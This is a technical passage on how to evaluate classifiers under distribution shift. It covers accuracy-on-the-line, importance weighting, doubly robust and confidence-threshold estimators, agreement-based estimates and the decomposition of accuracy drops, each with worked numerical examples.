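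For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift compared with the same model before the intervention. In the coin-toss example it is almost −16 points. They ask for effective and relative robustness to both be positive, and some real methods don't meet this standard. One of their tests counts a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames. On this test, models trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points, so they were less accurate under shift than models without the special training.

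### How closely models follow the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on source and target data and plotted the two accuracies against each other. R² in the table is the share of the variation in target accuracy, measured on the probit scale, that the fitted line explains.

| Source | Target | R² | Models |
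|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
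| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 | – |

On CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more of the training data or changing a model's settings moved the model along the line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy under shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rates at which models agree with one another can also follow a line, which is useful when the target data has no labels.

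The relation was weakest on Camelyon17. Among models that were about 95% accurate on tissue slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

ImageNet-A, which consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, is a different kind of exception. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores rise steeply among models with higher ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50. With a single line, some models would have seemed robust only because of where they fell on the bend in the trend.

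The right line can also depend on pretraining. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the source data followed the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a different one. Comparing a pretrained wildlife model with a line fitted to models trained from scratch would therefore mix the effect of pretraining with the effect of anything else new about the model.

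Even when R² is high, models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ under shift. Suppose that about two-thirds of the models score between 63% and 91% under shift, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.99, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.05, or 1.4 percentage points near 80% accuracy. Two models with the same ordinary accuracy would then typically differ by about 2 points under shift, which is as large as many of the differences that developers use to choose between models.

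### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which models have to fall near a line. Two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. Inputs with label y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)).

The shift then changes μ to αμ + bΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction and α, b and γ are constants. The classifier's accuracy on the probit scale becomes

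(α θ·μ + b θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero. This leaves α/γ times the old value, so all linear classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ, whatever their accuracy. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, Miller and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour and random-feature models also followed the line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

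The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier's weights. If the shift acts on a feature that some models use and others ignore, such as the background in Waterbirds, θ·Δ differs from model to model and the linear relationship can break down. The covariance of the noise also matters. When Miller and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 with noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, as their theory had suggested.

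### The case that ordinary accuracy is enough

If models follow a line, the one with the highest ordinary accuracy also has the highest accuracy under shift, so testing under shift won't change which one to choose. Taori and colleagues found few ways to give a model effective robustness, meaning accuracy under shift above what the line predicts. Most methods designed for robustness gave none on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more varied data, but the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points and one trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, while one trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection had −0.23.

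A summary score can make ordinary test accuracy look like a better predictor of accuracy under shift than it is. Tran and colleagues count ordinary test performance as part of robust generalisation, alongside performance under covariate and subpopulation shift. If a tester averages all three, a model that improves only on the ordinary tests still gets a higher score. To check how well ordinary accuracy predicts the other two, the tester has to leave the ordinary tests out of the average.

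Miller and colleagues conclude that where source and target accuracy fall on a line, picking the best model on the source also picks the best one for the target, and that similar shifts will probably have a line too. But they say researchers should not work only on ordinary accuracy.

Developers also need to know the slope and offset of the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, and they can't work these out from source accuracy alone. A developer who knows only that a model scores 90% on the source can't tell whether to expect 85% or 60% on the target. A shift test is therefore needed to find out how accurate the models will be, even when ordinary test accuracy already shows which is best.

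### Models that gain on the source and lose on the target

In principle, the relation can also run the other way. Suppose a Waterbirds model judges a share w of the images by the background, which gives the right answer 95% of the time in the source and 50% in the target. It judges the rest by the bird, with accuracy r in both. Then

source accuracy = (1 − w)r + 0.95w and target accuracy = (1 − w)r + 0.50w.

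Among models that all have w = 0.4, as bird-recognition accuracy r rises from 70% to 90%, source accuracy rises from 80% to 92% and target accuracy from 62% to 74%. The correlation is perfectly positive, although every model loses 18 points because of the background. Among models that all have r = 85%, as background use w rises from 0 to 1, source accuracy rises from 85% to 95% while target accuracy falls from 85% to 50%, so the correlation is negative. The data are the same in both cases, so the sign of the correlation depends on which models the researcher plots.

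Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations for this reason. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained about 24,000 more with a method that penalises models for relying on the same features as one another.

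Among the standard models, more passes through the data tended to raise accuracy slightly on the training hospitals and lower it on the new one. The more varied models extended this trend over a much wider range, with accuracy at the new hospital first rising and then falling as accuracy on the training hospitals increased. When Teney and colleagues kept only the standard models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern.

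This experiment alone is a limited challenge to the line, because Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception and the clearest part of the trend comes from models that few developers would train. The results on other datasets matter more in practice. Teney and colleagues trained models on five more datasets, using standard training and several other common methods, and found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four. On Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, the version of a model with the best ordinary accuracy during training was often not the most accurate under shift. Many developers keep whichever version scores highest on held-out source data, so on such datasets they may discard one that is more accurate under shift.

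Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, tested models on coloured versions of the MNIST digits, where colour is a spurious cue. Source and target accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. They saw the same reversal on satellite images with an added spurious cue and noisy labels. The positive relation returned when they either removed the noise or stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

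### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the positive linear relationship between source and target accuracy. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether models avoid spurious correlations, but the target data, unlike the Waterbirds test set, may not break those correlations. In that case, a model that relies on them does well on both source and target data.

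*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states that the non-causal correlation in a suitable target must be reversed or weak enough compared with the noise. It shows that ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift are not strongly positively correlated on benchmarks with a reversal. In the 2025 paper, Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions and audit the leading datasets. Most still show accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign that these datasets are misspecified. They suggest building benchmarks from events that change a correlation abruptly, such as a pandemic.

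A benchmark can be called "misspecified" only for a particular use. If model accuracy on a hospital's own records follows the line, ordinary test accuracy ranks models correctly for that hospital, whether or not they use spurious features. The same result is weak evidence about a second hospital, where those features might fail. The sign of the correlation is also imperfect evidence about a benchmark, because models that all use the background equally will produce a positive line even on a target where the background has become useless.

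### Failures inside a positive average

A benchmark can also follow the line as a whole while containing many examples that do not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

1. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the source and measured each model's ordinary accuracy.
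2. They recorded which target examples each model classified correctly.
3. For a chosen subset size, an optimiser searched for the target examples on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with ordinary accuracy.
4. They measured the correlation again on models that had played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

| Dataset | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
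|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the models learned from four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the target was a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on the whole target and −0.60 on the subset. Both correlations are possible if accuracy changes much more on the images outside the subset. Suppose a 10-point gain in ordinary accuracy comes with a 2-point loss on 77% of the target and a 30-point gain on the other 23%. Accuracy on the whole target then rises by 0.23 × 30 − 0.77 × 2, or about 5.4 points.

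A large subset that reverses the ranking of only two models is less surprising than it seems. If model A alone is right on 200 of 1,000 examples and model B alone on 100, removing 101 of A's 200 leaves 899 examples on which B is ahead. The evidence from OODSelect is stronger because the reversal also appears in models that were not used in the search. It persisted, though with a different strength, when those models came from different architecture families. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method does more than pick out hard images.

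It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the whole target, so the subset contains about 86% of all images with that label. A random subset of the same size would contain about 77%. A doctor couldn't use such a small difference to recognise the patients at risk. A different labelling standard in the fifth collection could also produce a reversal, because models that had learned the old standard best would disagree most with the new labels. Relabelling a sample from the subset would help to show whether the cause is the labelling or a spurious correlation.

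Salaudeen and colleagues' main claim in the preprint's abstract is that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. In the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they write that it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits the results better, since the reversal covers most of the X-rays but only a small part of PACS.

A subset that exposes failures in models trained on one source may not do so for a model pretrained on much broader data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images with text, without training them on the source. On the selected examples, the correlations were positive again, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against reading this as robustness, because source and target may both have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

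A tester with labeled target data can check the relation by plotting each candidate model's accuracy under shift against its ordinary test accuracy, including versions saved at different points in training, and then repeating the plot for each important group. With few models, the estimated correlation is very uncertain. A correlation of 0.90 across 20 independent models has a 95% interval from about 0.76 to 0.96, and the true uncertainty is greater when models share an architecture or pretraining data, because they are not independent.

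## Estimating accuracy when the new data have no labels

The comparisons in the previous section need labelled target data. Often a tester has thousands of new images or patient records but no labels for them, because labelling takes an expert's time or nobody knows the outcome yet. The tester can still estimate accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, but only by assuming something about how the source and target distributions are related.

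### Reweighting the source test set

Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in the source, q(x) its frequency in the target, and c(x) the probability that the model's answer to x is correct. Under covariate shift, c(x) is the same in both settings because p(y | x) is. Accuracy on the target is then

Σ q(x) c(x) = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the source in which each example has importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). With n labelled source examples, the estimate is (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method needs overlap because an input with p(x) = 0 never appears in the source sample, however common it is in the target.

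Take the classifier that is 95% accurate in daylight and 60% at night, and suppose the mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50. Each daylight image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 1,000 source images, the model is right on 855 of the 900 daylight images and 60 of the 100 night images, so the estimate is

(0.556 × 855 + 5 × 60)/1,000 = 77.5%,

which is the true accuracy on the new mix.

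Half of this estimate comes from only 100 images, so it is less precise than a test on 1,000 target images would be. The effective sample size is the number of random target examples that would give about the same precision. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives the usual formula, n/(1 + Var(w)). Here the variance of the weights is 1.78, so the 1,000 labelled images have an effective sample size of about 360. For a shift to 10/90, it would be 123.

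*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to defend as more than a rule of thumb. One problem is that it takes into account only the weights, not how the model's errors are distributed. In this example, the heavily weighted night images are also those on which the model's results vary most. With exactly 900 daylight and 100 night images, the standard error of the estimate is 2.5 points, the same as would be expected from about 280 random target images.

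### Estimating the weights

In practice the tester rarely knows p(x) and q(x), but can estimate their ratio with a second classifier. The tester pools the source and target inputs, marks where each came from, and trains the classifier to predict the origin. If g(x) is its estimate of the probability that x came from the target, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = [g(x)/(1 − g(x))] × (number of source inputs/number of target inputs).

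With 1,000 inputs each from the source and the target, the pool has 100 night images from the source and 500 from the target. A good classifier therefore gives night images g = 500/600, so their odds and weight are both 5. Computing these weights doesn't require labels for the original task.

Weighting the source images can't show how a model performs on kinds of target images that the source lacks. Suppose half the target images show fog, the other half are split evenly between daylight and night, and the source has no foggy images. The correct weights for the source images are then 0.278 and 2.5, and they average 0.5 instead of 1 because half the target has no counterpart in the source. Many testers divide by the sum of the weights, which hides this shortfall and raises the estimate to 77.5%, but that figure describes only the half of the target without fog. Overall accuracy could be anywhere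 from 38.8%, if the model fails on every foggy image, to 88.8%, if it gets them all right.

Now suppose that 0.1% of source images and 10% of target images are foggy. Each foggy source image has a weight of 100, so in a sample of 1,000 source images, a single foggy one can move the estimate by 10 points. There is also a 37% chance that the sample contains no foggy images. The calculated effective sample size would then be misleadingly high, because the large weights that should lower it are missing. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, the formula also becomes highly unreliable when a few weights are extremely large.

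The weights also depend on which features the origin classifier uses. If the features reveal a difference unrelated to the model's errors, such as a new image file format, the classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, which makes the weights useless. With too few features, the two sets appear to overlap well, but the covariate shift assumption may not hold given those features, as in Lin and colleagues' altered maths problems.

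### Doubly robust estimation

The tester can also use the source labels to fit a model m(x) of the probability that the original model is right on input x, then average m(x) over the target inputs to estimate accuracy. This avoids large importance weights, but any error in m carries over into the estimate.

Doubly robust estimation starts from that average and uses the weighted source data to correct it:

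estimate = average of m(x) over the target + average of w(x)[c − m(x)] over the source.

The second term measures how far m was off on examples whose correctness is known, weighted to resemble the target. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, state the remaining error compactly. With ŵ and m as the estimated functions, w and c(x) as the true ones, it is the source average of

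(w(x) − ŵ(x)) × (m(x) − c(x)).

The product is zero if either factor is zero, so the estimate is correct if either the weights or m is right.

The table applies this to the move from 90/10 to 50/50, ignoring sampling error. The wrong weights, 0.667 and 4, would be correct if the new mix were 60/40. The wrong m sets the model's accuracy at night to 80%.

| Method | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
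|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| Average of m alone, m correct | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Average of m alone, m wrong | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Doubly robust, m correct | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Doubly robust, m wrong | 77.5% | 79.5% |

When both parts are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is off by 2 points, compared with 3.5 for weighting alone and 10 for the average of m alone. Overfitting can bias the result unless the tester fits m and the weights on different examples from those used for the final averages. The method still assumes covariate shift and overlap, and a change in p(y | x) would make both parts unreliable.

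### Thresholding the model's confidence

Importance weighting is hard for images because the origin classifier can use so many features. Several methods use the model's own confidence instead. The simplest takes the model's highest probability on each target input and uses the average as the accuracy estimate. This works only if the model is calibrated on the target. The classifier in the first section gives every answer 95% confidence, so its estimated accuracy would be 95% on any mix of daylight and night.

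Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs the confidences only to keep a stable relation to the number of errors:

1. Give each prediction a score, either the highest probability or the negative entropy, Σ pⱼ log pⱼ over the labels j. Both are high when the model is confident.
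2. On held-out source data, find the threshold at which the share of predictions scoring below it equals the error rate.
3. Apply the same threshold to the unlabelled target data. The share scoring above it is the estimated accuracy.

If a model makes 85 errors on 1,000 source images, ATC sets the threshold just above the 85th lowest score. If 225 of 1,000 target images then score below it, the estimated accuracy is 77.5%. The 85 source images below the threshold may not be the ones the model got wrong, because ATC matches only the totals.

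Garg and colleagues first rescaled the confidences to be calibrated on the source. They then compared ATC with average confidence and with the disagreement between two networks trained from different random starting points, used to estimate the error rate. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
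|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new collection | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, unseen subclasses | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living-26, unseen subclasses | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. Overlap fails only in the two rows with unseen subclasses.

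To explain when ATC works, Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier with one feature that determines the label and one spurious feature. ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the strength of the spurious correlation changes, as in Waterbirds. It overestimates accuracy if the determining feature covers a narrower range in the target, so that clear-cut cases disappear. Correct importance weights would handle this second case, because it is still a covariate shift with full overlap, but ATC needs assumptions beyond covariate shift.

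### Using the agreement between models

The agreement method builds on the trend line of the previous section, which relates source accuracy to target accuracy on the probit scale. Fitting that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues report in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that for neural networks, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer tend to follow a line with nearly the same slope and offset. Agreement needs no labels, so a tester can fit the line to agreement and use it for accuracy:

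1. Collect several networks trained for the task.
2. Measure each network's accuracy on held-out source data.
3. For each pair, measure the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, on the source and on the target.
4. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
5. Apply that line to each network's source accuracy.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of source inputs and 75.8% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 91.9%. On the probit scale, these are the points (1, 0.7) and (2, 1.4), and the line through them has a slope of 0.7 and an offset of 0. For a network that is 90% accurate on the source, the same line gives an estimated target accuracy of 81.5%.

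A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular network agrees with the others on the target. For every pair, it sets

average target accuracy = target agreement + slope × (average source accuracy − source agreement),

with all quantities on the probit scale. It then solves these equations together for the unknown target accuracies, which takes at least three networks. Versions of one network saved during training can stand in for separately trained ones, though the estimates were slightly worse. On ImageNetV2, saved versions gave an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.1 for separate networks.

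| Target data | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, later years | 0.995 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 points | 4.4 points |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 points | 12.1 points |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.23 | 5.5 points | 11.9 points |

The method's main advantage is that the tester can check it before trusting it. When the agreement points are scattered, as for Camelyon17, accuracy probably doesn't follow a line either. However, a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. CIFAR-10.2 has the highest R² in the table but an error of almost 4 points, because its accuracy line has a different slope from its agreement line (0.77 against 0.84). This also contradicts Baek and colleagues' statement that errors are at most 2% where agreement follows a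 line. They observed matching slopes in neural networks but did not prove that the slopes must match, and they did not find the same pattern in other kinds of model, such as random forests.

### Later comparisons

Later comparisons found larger errors for ATC than Garg and colleagues had reported. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested nine methods against their own, FRAP, in 18 image settings. These are some of the average errors:

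| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two networks | 14.9 points |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 points |
| Average confidence | 12.3 points |
| ATC | 8.5 points |
| COTT (compares whole distributions of predictions) | 6.7 points |
| FRAP | 6.5 points |

On new collections of CIFAR-10 images, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by about 12 to 13 points, compared with 2.9 in the original study. Li and colleagues included versions of each model saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. Baek and colleagues had already found that ATC does badly on models with low target accuracy. On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC's error with the entropy score was only 1.5 points.

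FRAP blends the tested model's predictions with those of a second model, CLIP, measures how well the tested model matches the blend, and then applies a threshold as ATC does. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's, so most of FRAP's accuracy doesn't come from the information in CLIP's predictions. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error was 12.4 points, while that of plain average confidence was 2.0, so the ranking of methods in one setting is a poor guide to their ranking in another. The comparison doesn't include the agreement method.

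In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), ATC's average error ranged from 2.9 to 35.6 points depending on the shift. Setting a separate threshold for each class cut the largest error to 27.4 points but raised the smallest to 3.6.

Other methods use labelled examples of earlier shifts to learn how a change in confidence relates to a change in accuracy. Garg and colleagues tried this on Living-17, fitting the relation on known subclasses and applying it to unseen ones. The fitting reduced the average error of a confidence-based method from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without it. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to new models by training an evaluator on many reference models and artificial shifts. This approach depends on the new model and shift resembling those used to train the evaluator.

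### Why every method needs an assumption

All these methods estimate accuracy from the model, the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs. Two target datasets can have identical inputs but different labels, and any such method must give the same estimate for both. If the model's true accuracies on them are 80% and 65%, the estimate is wrong by at least 7.5 points for one of them.

This can happen with quite ordinary shifts. In Storkey's spam example, half of all source email is spam, and the word "prize" appears in 60% of spam and 5% of legitimate email. A filter that flags every message with the word is 77.5% accurate. Suppose that in a new batch of unlabelled email, the share of messages containing "prize" has fallen from 32.5% to 10.5%. Under label shift, spam has become rarer, down to 10% of email, and the filter's accuracy is

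0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%.

Under covariate shift, a message with or without the word is as likely to be spam as before, and accuracy is

0.105 × 92.3% + 0.895 × 70.4% = 72.7%.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled messages perfectly, so more of them wouldn't settle the question.

Garg and colleagues prove that if the classifier can be any function, its target accuracy can be determined if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible p(y | x) for the target. Knowing that p(y | x) would also give the best possible classifier for the target, so estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as solving the original task.

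The assumption is often doubtful in practice. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that new surroundings and sensing conditions can change the probability that a given radar echo comes from a real target. The relation between confidence and error measured on old echoes may then no longer hold, so both average confidence and ATC can fail.

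### Outcomes known only for selected people

So far, every example in the source data has had a label. But a hospital learns whether a patient has high troponin, a sign of heart damage, only if a doctor orders the test, and a bank learns whether someone would repay a loan only if it grants them one. A model's accuracy on tested patients may differ considerably from its accuracy on all patients, even in the same hospital.

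*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for this selection and covariate shift together. Each tested source patient counts w(x)/π(x) times, where π(x) is the probability that a source patient with features x gets the test. Untested patients count zero times. If doctors test one in five older patients (π(x) = 0.2), and older patients are twice as common at the new hospital (w(x) = 2), each tested older patient counts 2/0.2 = 10 times. Ulichney and Coston build a doubly robust estimator on this weighting.

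They tried it on intensive-care records from several US hospitals, with simulated outcomes so they knew the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source. Correcting for covariate shift alone overestimated the model's error, and the bias grew as testing depended more strongly on patients' features. Their estimator's advantage was less clear in the total error of the estimates, which includes random variation. At two of the three hospitals, one of the simpler corrections did about as well, and at the third the intervals were too wide to rank the methods.

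With real test results, the methods' estimates sometimes differed considerably, but we can't tell which was right without the untested patients' outcomes. The correction also assumes that the recorded features account for who gets tested. If doctors order a test because a patient looks unwell but don't record this, the estimate is biased. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every method became more biased as such a hidden factor grew stronger.

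### Imperfect substitute labels

Correct labels are sometimes scarce, while substitutes such as another model's judgements are easy to get in large numbers. Shi and colleagues estimate how well a model trained on substitute labels would predict the correct ones in a new population. They use a small sample with correct labels, a larger one with substitute labels, and an unlabelled one from the target population. They weight each labelled sample separately, because each may differ from the target in a different way. They use the correctly labelled sample to correct for errors in predicting the true outcome, and the substitute sample to correct for errors in estimating the model being tested.

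One test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Shi and colleagues used 2,816 early comparisons judged by people, 3,590 later ones judged by language models, and a target set of 1,499 still later ones whose human choices were hidden. They estimated an AUROC of 0.848 on the target set, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. The AUROC calculated from the hidden choices was 0.810 to 0.812, just below the interval.

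Shi and colleagues take this as support because all the figures are above 0.80 and the revealed ones measure something slightly different, the performance of the fitted model rather than of its ideal version. But their corrections had moved the estimate away from the revealed value. The estimate was about 0.797 without any correction and about 0.825 with only the correction from human labels.

In a second test, the task was to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash supplied the substitute labels. Applying both corrections raised the estimate from 0.707 to 0.866, much closer to the revealed value of 0.855. Together, the two tests show that the method can remove a large bias but can also add a small one.

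### A procedure

A tester with unlabelled target data can proceed in three steps.

1. **Check overlap.** Train a classifier to separate source from target, and calculate the weights on examples that it was not trained on. Their average should be close to 1. Report the largest weight and the effective sample size, and look at the target inputs that the classifier finds least like the source. If the source lacks a type of input, the tester has to label some examples of it.
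2. **Estimate accuracy by two methods with different assumptions.** Doubly robust estimation needs overlap and covariate shift, while the agreement method needs several networks and a line that fits. If the results are far apart, at least one assumption is wrong. If they are close, both could still be wrong, because a change in p(y | x) can mislead both. Record the two estimates before looking at any target labels.
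3. **Label a small random sample from the target.** With 200 labels and an accuracy near 77.5%, the 95% interval is about ±6 points. That is enough to tell 77.5% from 91.5%, but not from 80%. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

The unlabelled data can make the labelled sample go a little further. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, study estimates of the form

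accuracy in the labelled sample + ω × (average prediction for all target inputs − average prediction for the labelled sample).

For accuracy, the prediction can be m(x), the estimated probability that the model is right. Suppose 110 of the 200 labelled images are night images, although night images make up half of the target, and the model is right on 76% of the sample. The average of m is 75.75% in the sample and 77.5% in the target as a whole. With ω = 1, the corrected estimate adds this 1.75-point difference to 76%, giving 77.75%.

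Zou and colleagues prove that in large samples, with ω chosen well, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone, even if the predictions are poor. In this example the gain is modest, since 200 labels give about the precision that 240 would give alone. The method requires the labelled images to be a random sample of the target, so the tester shouldn't pick the ones on which the model is least confident.

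If the interval from the labelled sample excludes both earlier estimates, the tester should report the labelled result and look for a change in p(y | x) or a type of input missing from the source data.

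## Finding out why accuracy fell

A labelled sample from the target can show that a model's accuracy has fallen without showing why. Changed inputs and changed labels need different remedies, so a tester has to work out how much of the drop came from each.

### Why the order of changes matters

The classifier from earlier sections is 95% accurate in daylight and 60% at night, and 90% of source images show daylight. Suppose a new site has an even mix of day and night images and labels some daylight images differently, which lowers daylight accuracy to 90%. Overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 75%, a drop of 16.5 points.

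| | Source accuracies (95%, 60%) | Target accuracies (90%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 mix | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| 50/50 mix | 77.5% | 75.0% |

Changing the mix first lowers accuracy to 77.5%, so the inputs account for 14 points of the drop and the conditional shift for the other 2.5. Changing the labels first lowers accuracy to 87%, so the conditional shift accounts for 4.5 points and the inputs for the other 12.

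Both calculations are correct. The new labels lowered accuracy by 5 points on daylight images and did not change it on night images. The drop due to conditional shift is therefore 5 points times the share of daylight images in the reference distribution, which is the mix the tester uses for the comparison. Saying that conditional shift caused 27% of the drop means little unless the tester names the reference distribution, because calculating in the other order gives 15%.

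Averaging the two orders gives 13 and 3.5 points, but requires all four numbers in the table. If the source and target didn't overlap, for example because only the target had foggy images, there would be no equivalent of the 77.5%.

### A reference distribution that both settings share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by comparing source and target labels only on inputs that occur in both settings. With p(x) and q(x) as the frequencies of an input in the source and the target, their shared distribution is

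s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

An input is common in s only if it is common in both settings. In the example, daylight gets 0.9 × 0.5/1.4 = 0.321 and night gets 0.1 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.083. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 79.4% and 20.6%. The drop then splits into three terms:

| Term | What changes | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Source mix to shared mix, with source labels | 91.5% to 87.8% | 3.7 points |
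| Conditional | Source labels to target labels, on the shared mix | 87.8% to 83.8% | 4.0 points |
| New inputs | Shared mix to target mix, with target labels | 83.8% to 75.0% | 8.8 points |

The shared-inputs term is large when hard inputs already in the source have become more common. The new-inputs term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source. Foggy images would have zero weight in s, so any loss on them would fall under new inputs. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and it is often safer to add them together, which gives 12.5 points here.

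Other formulas for s are also possible. Using the smaller of p(x) and q(x) changes the conditional term from 4.0 points to 4.2. Cai and colleagues found that such choices made little difference to the conclusions in their experiments.

To estimate the terms from equal numbers of source and target examples, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as for importance weights.
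2. Weight each source example by the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the estimated probability that it came from the source.
3. Calculate the model's accuracy on both weighted samples.
4. Subtract in the order shown in the table.

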